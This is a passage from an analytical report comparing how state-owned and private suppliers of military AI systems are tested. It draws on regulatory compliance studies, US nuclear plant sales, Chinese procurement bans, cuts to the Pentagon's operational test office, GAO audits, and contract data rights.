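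This advantage depends on the ministry knowing what its developer is doing. In the model, the public manager avoids harmful cost cuts because the official can see them and must approve them. An official who cannot tell that the engineers skipped the winter pictures cannot object, and a state-owned firm could then make the same harmful cuts as a private one.

### Deadlines, rescue and repeat orders

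Public managers often have several reasons to hurry, though the basic model assumes they have none. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) point out in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that public managers answer to elected officials and voters, pursue ambiguous goals, and need political support to raise the money to comply with safety rules. If a minister has promised drones by a certain date, the manager of a state-owned firm may lose more by delivering them late than by delivering drones that nobody has tested in snow.

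Hart and colleagues also consider officials who do not act in the public interest. A corrupt politician will privatise too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a facility it can own than a manager will for a job the government can take away. A politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs will privatise too little. Which problem is bigger varies by country, so the model does not imply that one kind of ownership is best everywhere.

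State-owned firms may also expect the government to rescue them. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, an idea that Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, takes from János Kornai. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it can rely on state aid or on subsidies from other parts of the business, instead of having to cover its costs from its own revenue. A manager who expects a rescue has less to fear from a failed product but also less need to save money on tests, so a soft budget constraint could make a product either more or less safe.

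Private arms makers can have soft budgets too. If a government has only one supplier of a system it needs, it will probably pay for the repairs whether the supplier is state-owned or private.

A private firm's main incentive to be careful is the prospect of future sales. Konisky and Teodoro cite research showing that firms that break environmental rules can lose more in market share and share value than they pay in fines. The incentive works only if customers find out about faults and can buy elsewhere. When American start-ups sent Ukraine autonomous drones, its forces quickly discovered their faults. Toh and Ayoub describe the drones as error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam, and Ukraine has made only limited use of them. In peacetime, a supplier might sell such drones for years before anyone tried to jam them.

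Someone also has to enforce the penalties in a contract. Hart and colleagues describe a private detention centre in New Jersey that a company called ESMOR ran for the American immigration service. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages, and private ownership gave it a motive to cut corners. The contract allowed it to hire former warehouse guards, but it broke the contract by not training them properly. It also told guards not to share information with the immigration officials on site, and encouraged the service to reassign an official who had complained. The service let the corner-cutting continue by not doing all it could to enforce the contract. In June 1995 the detainees rioted and the guards ran away.

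### Whether governments punish their own facilities

Konisky and Teodoro tested whether American regulators treat public and private facilities alike. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The researchers compared public facilities with private ones of the same type, controlling for factors such as size, past violations, local poverty, state and year.

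Public facilities broke the rules more often on all four measures:

| Measure | Average for all facilities | Public facilities compared with private ones (as a share of the average) |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks air rules during the year | just over 11% | 9% higher |
| Power plant or hospital is a high-priority violator | just over 5% | 20% higher |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 14% higher |
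| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.69 | 29% higher |

The gaps for power plants and hospitals are only about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the air law, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the wider group mixes very different facilities.

Monitoring violations are the most relevant to AI because they are failures of testing and disclosure. A water utility commits one when its staff take too few samples, analyse them badly or report problems late. These violations also depend more on management than health violations do, since a utility cannot control how clean its river is. The gap between public and private utilities was largest for monitoring violations.

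Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one for breaking the rules. They did still punish public bodies, and the differences in other sanctions were small and not statistically significant, at 1% for any punishment under the air law and 3% for formal action against water utilities.

Konisky and Teodoro give several reasons for this reluctance. A fine on a public body falls on the same public the regulator serves, and a regulator cannot close the only water utility in town. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, and then got Congress to exempt the dam.

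Some of this applies to state-owned arms companies. They have powerful allies, and fining one would only move money within the government. However, most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, while the federal government set the rules. A defence ministry that owns its supplier is closer to it than the federal environmental agency is to a town's waterworks, so the ministry could be even more lenient. But the ministry's own forces suffer when a weapon fails, which gives it a motive to punish that an environmental regulator lacks. An arms company may also be able to pass the cost of compliance on to the ministry more easily than a town could pass on its own costs.

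America's nuclear weapons complex would be a closer parallel because it is both military and government-owned. Konisky and Teodoro cite research on it when they describe the clean-up from past government activities as immense. The scale of the clean-up is evidence that governments can harm the public for a long time without stopping themselves, but it does not show that private owners would have done better.

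### What happened when nuclear plants changed hands

Commercial nuclear power can be used to test whether the profit motive makes owners careless. From the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, but the new owners sold power in competitive markets, so they lost revenue whenever a reactor was out of service.

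*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, which controls for national trends and lasting differences between plants. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Her summary for a London School of Economics blog (Hausman, 2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. Her estimates are noisy because such events are rare. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10% gain in operating efficiency, so the plants did not become safer by running less.

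Later research casts doubt on the improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects what it identifies as problems with data and method, and finds much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. None of these effects are statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Together, the studies give little reason to think that the sales made reactors more dangerous, but only weak evidence that the sales made them safer.

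Hausman's explanation is that the owner of an unsafe plant risks a long, expensive shutdown. She stresses that this incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close plants. She also warns that the available measures do not directly capture the risk of a catastrophe, that owners would not bear its full cost, and that they might skip repairs on a plant close to retirement.

The sales are only indirect evidence about state ownership. As Benson explains, an American "public utility" serves the public but may have private owners, so the main change was in how owners earned money. Benson's study covers reactors around the world and measures reliability, not safety. He finds large improvements after liberalisation in the United States and Canada, and modest ones or none elsewhere. He also cites research on Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned companies. Forced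 outages fell by 25%, so a government can improve how a plant runs without selling it.

Regulators' scrutiny may matter as much as the owner's incentives. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors whose operating licence reviews took 10% longer later had about 4% fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, but it holds after controlling for many other factors. A licensing review resembles the tests that an armed force might require before accepting an AI system.

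Military AI lacks the main conditions that may have kept private reactor owners careful. A reactor earns money every hour it runs, so its owner loses revenue as soon as a fault shuts it down. A drone maker has usually been paid before its drone fails in combat, and it may never hear about the failure. The Pentagon can refuse to field a drone, but it also wants the drone, which gives it a conflict of interest that a nuclear regulator does not have.

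### Bans and purges in China

China punishes both private and state-owned military suppliers, but in different ways. On 8 February 2026, the PLA announced that it had banned Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company with 266 employees, from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified materials in a bid. The ban also covered the company's legal representative and its bidding agent (Sun, 2026, *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, The Diplomat).

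100 Trust was banned despite being well connected. It had clearance for classified projects, had won some of the PLA's largest contracts to integrate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and said that Xi Jinping had reviewed its products three times. Sun suspects that the PLA's demand for fast delivery tempts small firms to overstate what they can do, which would make the case relevant to safety. But the falsified papers could as easily have concerned the company's finances as its software, and a ban for lying in a bid does not show that the PLA would ban a firm for poor testing.

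A small firm may also be able to avoid the penalty. Sun argues that the person who controls a small company can escape American sanctions by dissolving it and registering the same team under a new name. The PLA made its own penalty harder to avoid in this way by also banning the legal representative, though the engineers could still move to a new company.

The PLA could hardly impose the same ban on a state group, because a year without CASC's missiles would hurt the PLA at least as much as it would hurt CASC. The authorities have instead punished individuals, including the former heads of NORINCO and AVIC. They have also purged officers on the buying side. Sun cites a database from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that records the removal of more than 100 senior officers, many of them in connection with corrupt procurement.

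Harsh punishment of individuals may not produce better tests. Managers who fear for their careers have a reason to hide failed tests as well as to prevent them. Sun argues that the purge has also weakened the approval chains and oversight bodies between buyers and suppliers, just as the PLA was speeding up its purchases of AI. If he is right, the campaign has removed some of the people who would have checked the products, along with some corrupt officers.

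### Contract termination in the United States

The Pentagon can punish a private supplier by taking its business elsewhere, as the Army did when it moved Microsoft's headset contract to Anduril. That penalty followed a failure of the product itself, so it is better evidence about quality than the published accusations against Chinese managers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was instead about the limits the company placed on the use of its model.

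The threat of ending a contract is credible only while the Army has another supplier and can do without the product. Anduril could take over the headsets, and soldiers did not yet depend on them because Microsoft had failed to make them work. Software that units use every day would be much harder to replace. In 2025 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $10 billion for data integration, analytics and AI tools. If the Army connects its data and trains its staff around that software, ending the contract over a safety problem could disrupt its operations for months. Palantir would then have something like the soft budget of a state-owned firm, although private investors own it.

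Toh and Ayoub find that the Pentagon increasingly directs its AI spending to a handful of companies, and that industry leaders have gained a larger role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing the technology their companies sell. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called weapons buying "unacceptably slow" and ordered changes to speed it up. The Pentagon has also cut back its testing of major weapons. The companies may have influenced these cuts, but Hegseth may have wanted them anyway. State-owned firms can also obtain favourable rules, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did from Congress.

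Such influence can weaken a penalty without changing the contract. Suppose a supplier would lose $1 billion if testers found a serious fault, and they have a 10% chance of finding it. The supplier's expected loss is $100 million, so it is worth spending up to that much to remove the fault. If weaker testing rules reduce the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to $20 million, and a $50 million repair would cost the supplier more than it saves.

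## Independence of the tester from the developer

Whom testers work for affects how likely they are to find and report a serious fault. An argument for private supply can be made from two claims. The first is that a tester with nothing to gain from a product will report its faults more fully than one whose employer built it. The second is that buying from an outside company separates the developer from the tester, because the company wants to sell the product while the ministry only wants one that works. If both claims are true, safety evaluations of private suppliers' products should be better than those of state-owned firms' products.

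### What an independent tester adds

A developer's own tests can reveal more faults than independent tests, even though people with a stake in a result probably report fewer of the faults they find. A system's builders usually know best where to look. Suppose a recognition model has 20 serious faults. The developer's engineers find 16 but, with a sale at stake, report only 8 to the ministry. Outside testers who have only the finished product find 6 and report them all.

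The ministry would learn most by using both the developer's reports and outside testers. If the outsiders' 6 faults were a random selection from the 20, they would add three or four to the 8 the developer had reported, for a total of 11 or 12. The developer might also report more faults if its engineers expected outsiders to find them anyway. These numbers are invented, and the share of faults that outsiders found would depend heavily on how much of the model and its data they could see. Independent testers who lacked skill or access might add very little.

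### The buyer's own stake

The claim that buying a system separates its developer from its evaluator is weaker, because the programme office that buys the system is responsible for its cost and schedule. A fault that testers find late is therefore a problem for the office as well as the supplier. The office's staff may also have spent years telling their superiors that the armed forces need the system.

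The Army's augmented-reality headset shows that a buyer's independence from the developer can achieve little. Microsoft, a private company, built the headset, and Army officials ran the programme. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that those officials had not defined basic metrics for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it in battle. At a hearing in 2023, a congressman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion. The officials may have been careless rather than biased, but either way the Army spent heavily before it had a good answer about whether soldiers could wear the headset comfortably.

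A state-owned developer and its tester can still be separate organisations. China's state arms groups, for example, are separate from the People's Liberation Army, which buys from them under contract. A government that owns an arms company can also have a test body that answers to a different minister or to parliament. This separation may be incomplete, because both belong to the same government. American environmental regulators, for instance, are separate from the public power plants and hospitals they inspect, but were less likely to fine them than private ones. In-house development is more likely to combine the two roles, because the developer and the tester may report to the same commander.

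A ministry can lose some of its independence by letting a developer, whether state-owned or private, decide how to measure success. The PLA partly did this with the sensors on CASC's drone. The Pentagon has relied on Scale AI, a private company that sells it large language models, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. Scale AI's engineers probably know more about the subject than most officials, which is a good reason to consult them. But a supplier that helps choose the tests can favour the ones its product will pass, even if someone else runs them.

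Some industry leaders want to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software sufficiently. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the American aviation regulator's decision to let Boeing regulate itself on some matters. Experts believe that this arrangement played a role in the design flaws behind two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing was a private company and its regulator was a government agency, but this separation did not stop the regulator from handing part of the checking to Boeing.

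A ministry may also lack the staff to do its own checks. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked its vendors to fill in worksheets on how they met its guidelines for responsible AI. A 2022 review found that the Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

A government can privatise its testers, as Britain did when part of its defence research agency became the company QinetiQ. Such a company doesn't take orders from a minister as a government laboratory does, but it needs repeat business. If a ministry or an arms maker pays for its advice on a product, the company has a commercial reason not to hold up the programme, even if it owns no part of the product.

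### The Pentagon's operational test office

The United States has a test body outside its programme offices, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after concerns that inadequate testing was letting weak systems into service, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, which summarises an article in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. Most American arms makers were already private by then, so Congress evidently did not think that buying from private companies made the Pentagon independent enough to judge their weapons.

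The president nominates the director of the US Defense Department's operational test and evaluation office, and the Senate confirms the appointment (MeriTalk, *DoD downsizing operational test and evaluation office*). The office mainly oversees tests that others carry out. Its action officers each follow particular weapons programmes and assess whether the testing is good enough and what the results show.

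Experts cited by Lebanon24 say the office's findings have often embarrassed both arms companies and the military organisations that want weapons in service quickly. Some members of Congress have tried to abolish the office or stop it from delaying programmes. This is further evidence that the military customer often wants the same test result as the supplier.

The director is independent of the people who buy weapons but not of the Secretary of Defense. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, limited the director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. That was just under half of its previous 94 staff, 82 of whom were civilians, according to The Washington Times (2025). He also ended the office's contractor support, although its leaders could request exceptions. Hegseth wrote in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*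 (Department of Defense, 2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures for authorised civilian posts show a deeper cut than the total for all staff, followed by a partial recovery:

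| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Of the fifteen posts that the office regained, ten went to space and cyber and only one to land warfare, which had lost fifteen. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) gives a different figure for the original staff, 126, perhaps because it includes different posts or refers to a different date.

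The office also oversees fewer programmes. Its list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors. The number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three (265 programmes, 89 posts) to just under four (173 programmes, 45 posts). It would have risen to almost six if the list had not shrunk. The remaining programmes have therefore lost less staff attention than the cut in posts alone would suggest, partly because the office no longer oversees 92 others.

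Action officers told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, work outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. They also worried that the armed services could avoid some tests by choosing the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. These warnings come from people whose own office had lost most of its posts, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed because of the cut. But the office is less likely to find faults in programmes it has stopped examining.

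The independent testing office depends on outside help. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, analyses test results for the office and manages its repository of test data. When work on a support contract stopped, the office had worse access to test data for about two months.

Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Former senior defence officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that it could also speed up the fielding of weapons, but warned that it could remove critical independent oversight. The saving is about 0.03% of the Pentagon's $1 trillion budget for 2026. The Army spent five times that annual saving on the headset before the 2023 hearing. However,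 the test office had its full staff during those years, so restoring its staff would not guarantee that it caught the next such failure early.

Hegseth called some of the test office's functions redundant. They do overlap with existing work, because the armed services and their suppliers already evaluate weapons and any outside check repeats some of that evaluation. The repetition is wasteful if the first evaluation is sound, but Congress created the office because it doubted that those evaluations would always be sound.

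Private ownership of the suppliers did not prevent the cut. A minister could weaken the testers of a state-owned firm in the same way, perhaps with less resistance if the minister also controlled the firm. The main protection for testers is law, such as a requirement for a minimum number of staff or for certain tests.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are also subject to review by senior Pentagon leaders under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Toh and Ayoub explain that the directive applies different rules to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

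Before development of an autonomous weapon begins, senior leaders must review whether its design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before fielding, they must also verify that forces can use it within the laws of war. Unlike operational testing, which needs a product to test, the first review comes early enough for developers to change the design cheaply.

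Many military AI systems fall outside this review. If a drone's software marks tanks but an operator decides whether to strike, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if the operator approves almost everything the software marks. Toh and Ayoub recommend that Congress consider extending the review to some semi-autonomous systems. Senior leaders can also waive it in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Some weapons that use non-lethal force against equipment are also exempt.

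In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that it had never required any weapon to undergo senior review. This could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that met the definition, or that officials interpreted the definition narrowly. In 2023 the Pentagon declined to say whether this had changed. Since 2025 it has had to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and the duration. Congress will therefore know when the Pentagon waives a review, but not how rigorous the other reviews are.

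The update also changed the standard for testing. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures such as unintended attacks on civilians. The 2023 version requires tests only to "provide sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is arguably more accurate, because no test of a machine-learning system can rule out every failure. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient, so the officials who want the weapon have some freedom to decide.

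Senior leaders are more independent than a programme office because no single weapon determines their careers. But they still belong to the department that wants the weapons, and their superiors want those weapons soon. The directive applies to the Pentagon's weapons regardless of who develops them, so a state-owned supplier would face the same review as a private one.

### What American tests have found

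Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Project Maven's tools correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions. The rate dropped to 30% in falling snow, so a test with few snowy pictures would overstate how well the software worked on a winter front. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time.

Maven's 60% is hard to judge without knowing that soldiers managed 84%, and a supplier has little reason to provide that comparison. These figures are not enough to show whether Maven was worth using. They don't include false alarms, and military leaders credit the project with greatly reducing the time it takes to find and strike targets. The software may also have improved since 2024.

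A fast but less accurate tool could still be useful if soldiers checked its work carefully, but people tend to defer to automated systems, especially under time pressure. If soldiers who would have found 84% of the tanks on their own checked only the places the software flagged, they could do worse with it than without it. Testers therefore need to measure how well typical soldiers perform when using the software.

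An Air Force test in 2021 exposed a similar weakness. A target-recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25% of the time because the test footage was shot from a different perspective than its training footage. A developer who tested the system only on footage like its training data could have missed this without intending to deceive anyone. A separate tester helps here mainly because it may choose different footage.

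Some faults appear only when products from several companies are used together. During a Navy exercise off the coast of California, sailors struggled to coordinate and steer drone boats made by BlackSea Technologies and controlled by Anduril's Lattice software. The Navy ordered a safety stand-down, a halt to operations to address a safety problem. A mismatch between the two contractors' software had caused the trouble, and Anduril said it later fixed the mismatch. Each company could have tested its own product thoroughly without finding this fault, but the Navy was better placed to find it because it had both products.

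Anduril's drones also crashed in separate Army and Air Force tests. In response, the company acknowledged that it is important for tests to find problems "in controlled settings rather than in the field". A private supplier can therefore benefit from a customer's tests even when they embarrass it, at least if it can fix the fault and keep the contract.

These cases show that the American armed forces sometimes find serious faults in private suppliers' products. They do not show that private supply leads to better testing than state ownership, because all the suppliers named here were private. People outside the Pentagon tend to hear about tests when something goes badly wrong, so these cases also cannot show how often American testers find the faults that matter.

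### The 2026 audit of responsible AI

Most of these examples concern single products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a broader review published in October 2026, examined how the Pentagon implements what it calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy while adopting them quickly. The approach includes six tenets from a 2021 memo on matters such as verification, monitoring and oversight. The review's director told NPR that the department had signalled that people should implement the tenets, but that they were not rules.

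GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool. The projects included software to identify targets and to process surveillance. NPR's story, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, gives the main answers:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Team had identified risks in using the project "in an operational environment" | 6 |
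| Project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

Any AI system that identifies targets has some operational risks, so a team that has found them has done part of its job, and the first answer is not necessarily bad news. The other four teams might have had safe projects or early-stage ones, or they might not have looked hard enough. The number of identified risks doesn't show which of these is true.

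The other two answers are more worrying. If a project's requirements leave out the tenets, testers can pass the system without checking whether it meets them. If an official involved in building a system does not know whether anyone will monitor it, there is probably no firm plan to do so.

Ten projects are too few to support precise conclusions about the whole Pentagon, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. GAO drew its examples from selected parts of the department, but even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work, which may have made their answers too favorable.

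The Responsible AI Division, which should help such teams, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

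The division also lacks the independence of the operational test office. It belongs to the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who is in charge of developing and deploying AI across the department and also of checking that it is responsible. Combining these roles has some benefits, because people who understand the projects can give better advice and may hear about problems sooner. But if safety work would delay deployment, the same official has to decide which takes priority.

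In a speech in January 2026, Hegseth argued that, for national security, the risks of moving too slowly with military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This could be true of a particular system. If soldiers have no defence against enemy drones, one that works 70% of the time may save lives while engineers improve it. But someone has to measure that rate, and soldiers who believed it was 95% might take fatal risks. His argument therefore supports fielding imperfect systems more than it supports cutting the number of people who test them.

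### How Project Agincourt would judge systems

Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. It is supposed to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," according to the news site MeriTalk.

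The project would put robotics companies in direct contact with military units, and the Pentagon would evaluate new technologies together with those units. Purchasing and funding decisions would also move closer to the front line. Regional commanders could choose different mixes of systems, since a commander in the Pacific needs different drones from one in Europe. Only systems that performed well would receive further investment. West and Strasiser did not specify when operational testing would begin.

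Having soldiers test drones in combat has some advantages for safety evaluation. The soldiers do not profit from a drone's sale, and their lives may depend on it. They will also use it in ways that its designers didn't expect. Combat includes conditions that a test range may leave out, such as enemy jamming. Ukraine's forces quickly discovered faults in American drones this way.

Competition could also help where an independent tester is weak. A supplier that might lose the next contract has a reason to find faults in its product before officials do, and officials can reject one product without abandoning the whole programme. This is a better argument for private supply than the claim that buying from outside separates the developer from the tester. However, it applies only where a ministry has several capable suppliers, and state-owned firms could compete as well.

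The main limitation of a competition is that it ranks products without showing whether any of them is good enough. If five recognition models find between 40% and 60% of the tanks, the one that finds 60% wins, even though soldiers in the Maven comparison identified 84%. The organisers would need to set a minimum standard before the competition and be willing to reject every entrant if none meets it.

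Exercises are also too short to reveal rare faults. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 missions. In an exercise of 50 missions, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. It would take about 3,000 missions to raise the chance to 95%. An exercise can show that a drone crashes often or that soldiers cannot steer it, but 50 missions without an error are very weak evidence that a fault this rare is absent. Simulation and controlled tests can add many more trials, if they resemble real conditions closely enough.

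The project's two leaders are not neutral judges. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that West is on leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit and that both men report directly to Hegseth. In a memo of 30 November, they set deadlines for creating the new command, beginning on 4 December. A serious fault in a favoured drone could make the later deadlines harder to meet. Commanders who choose a system also acquire a stake in it, because its failure would show that they chose badly.

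Combat performance is the hardest of the three to judge fairly. The evidence arrives after the armed forces have started using the system, so soldiers and civilians suffer from the faults it reveals. The evidence may also be incomplete. A unit will usually notice when its drone crashes or misses a tank. If the drone destroys a civilian car that its software marked as a tank, the unit may record a successful strike unless someone inspects the wreck.

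## Access to models, data and failure reports

A unit that destroys a civilian car and reports a tank may still have records that could help a tester work out what happened, such as the drone's video, the software's confidence score for the target and the model version. The supplier often holds some of this evidence, so testers depend on what the supplier is required to hand over.

This dependence leads to an argument that state ownership should improve evaluation, because an owner can demand whatever testers need from its company, while a customer gets only what its contract grants. Good evaluation does generally need training data, code, test logs and notice of updates. The contrast between owners and customers is less certain, because an owner may not get what it demands and a customer can buy a great deal of access.

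### What a tester can learn about the drone

Suppose a ministry's tester is examining the drone's recognition model. What she can find out depends on what the firm gives her:

| The tester has | She can find out | She cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Error rates on her own pictures, including snowy ones if she has any | What the model trained on, or which faults the firm already knows about |
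| Training data and test logs as well | Gaps in the training pictures, overlap with her test pictures, failed tests that the firm logged but did not report | Which small changes to a picture would fool the model most reliably |
| The full model as well (code and learned parameters) | How to attack the model, and whether the drone in the field runs the version she tested | A readable rule for what the model counts as a tank, or its error rate in conditions that nobody has sampled |

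An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can discover its problem with snow if she thinks to test for it. With the training data, she doesn't have to guess, because she can count the snowy pictures and see that there are hardly any.

With access to the training data, she can also check whether her test was fair. Suppose she tests the model on 1,000 pictures, and 300 of them were also in the firm's training set. If the model gets 99% of those right and 85% of the others, its score is 0.3 × 99% + 0.7 × 85% = 89.2%, although its accuracy on new pictures is only 85%. The Pentagon's manual forbids such an overlap, but a tester who cannot see the training pictures has to take the developer's word that there is none.

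An evaluator who has the model's learned parameters can calculate which painted patch is most likely to fool it instead of trying patches at random. She can also run as many trials as she likes on her own computers, without showing the developer what she is testing for. But the parameters do not list the pictures used to train the model, so they are a poor substitute for the training data.

Updates are a problem at every level. If the firm hosts the model and changes it without notice, the tester will find out only if she reruns her tests and gets different results.

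### Price data and technical data

American purchasing rules deal separately with two kinds of information. Price data show what a product costs the supplier to make. Technical data show how it works and how it performed in tests. A tester mainly needs technical data, although price data could reveal that a supplier had budgeted nothing for new winter pictures. Three features of American contracts affect access:

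| Contract feature | Effect on price data | Effect on technical data |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | None | Determine what the government may do with the data it receives |
| Commercial-item exemption | Supplier does not have to certify its costs | Government often gets only the supplier's standard licence, unless it negotiates for more |
| "Other transaction" agreement | Largely open to negotiation | Largely open to negotiation |

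Under traditional data-rights rules, the government gets broad rights to use and share what it paid to develop, and narrower rights to what a company developed at its own expense. This puts the government at a disadvantage with general-purpose models, which companies developed mostly with private money. A right to share test logs is also useless if the contract never required the supplier to deliver them.

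Congress may strengthen these rights. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the next National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Both make "government purpose rights" the default, which would let the government use the data and share them with other contractors for its own purposes. The provisions are part of legislation on the right to repair equipment but could also help testers. The Senate version is narrower and does not address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors, which may well include the maker of a drone's recognition model.

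The commercial-item exemption is mainly about price. On larger contracts without competition, a supplier normally has to certify that its cost data are accurate and complete. A December 2025 law raised the threshold from $2 million to $10 million, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*. Commercial products are exempt because competition for ordinary customers should keep their prices down. But in the 1990s, Congress extended the exemption to military products "of a type" that the public uses. Toh and Ayoub report that Honeywell doubled the price of a Chinook helicopter engine after the engine gained commercial status.

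The Pentagon has applied the exemption to licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System and to Anduril's drone boats, although the armed forces need features that few commercial customers would want. Limits on contract clauses matter more to a tester than an inflated price, which does not by itself make a drone boat harder to test. Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims To Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* explains that the December 2025 law orders a list of the defence-specific clauses that the Pentagon may apply to commercial purchases, and bars it from requiring contractors to pass any others on to commercial subcontractors. If the list leaves out a clause on test logs, officials will find it harder to get the logs from the company that built the model.

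"Other transaction" agreements avoid most of the standard procurement rules. Congress created them as a pilot programme in 1989 to attract suppliers such as universities, and later extended them to the whole Defense Department. The Pentagon used them for the awards of up to $800 million to four AI companies. Hegseth has ordered officials to buy software by default through these agreements or through a procedure that treats every purchase as commercial. A skilled negotiator could use such an agreement to get better access than a standard contract provides, but if a rushed official forgot to ask for the training data, there would be no standard clause to require it.

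### What vendors left off their worksheets

A military customer that relies on asking vendors for information may get incomplete answers. The Defense Innovation Unit used worksheets on responsible AI to ask vendors, among other things, how they prevented manipulation of their models and how they evaluated performance. In its 2022 review, the unit found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes even basic details about how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon depended on vendors to monitor themselves.

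Some of the omissions may have been reasonable, since a vendor could fear that its secrets would reach a competitor, but that fear is a weak excuse for leaving out the basics. The principles behind the worksheets were not legally binding, although Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon could have written them into contracts. In 2025 the unit removed its guidelines from its website, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

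The review is evidence that some private vendors withheld information from their customer, but it does not show that state-owned firms would have filled in the worksheets better, or that officials without the right tools would have understood fuller answers.

### What an owner may not find out

A ministry can order a firm it owns to hand over its test logs, but the firm's managers decide what goes into the logs and often know more than the ministry about what is missing. A minister's deadline or fear of punishment can give managers a reason not to report failures.

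Public water utilities in the United States committed more monitoring violations than private ones, which is some evidence that public ownership does not make organizations more forthcoming. The evidence is indirect because the utilities were failing to meet a regulator's requirements, not their owners'.

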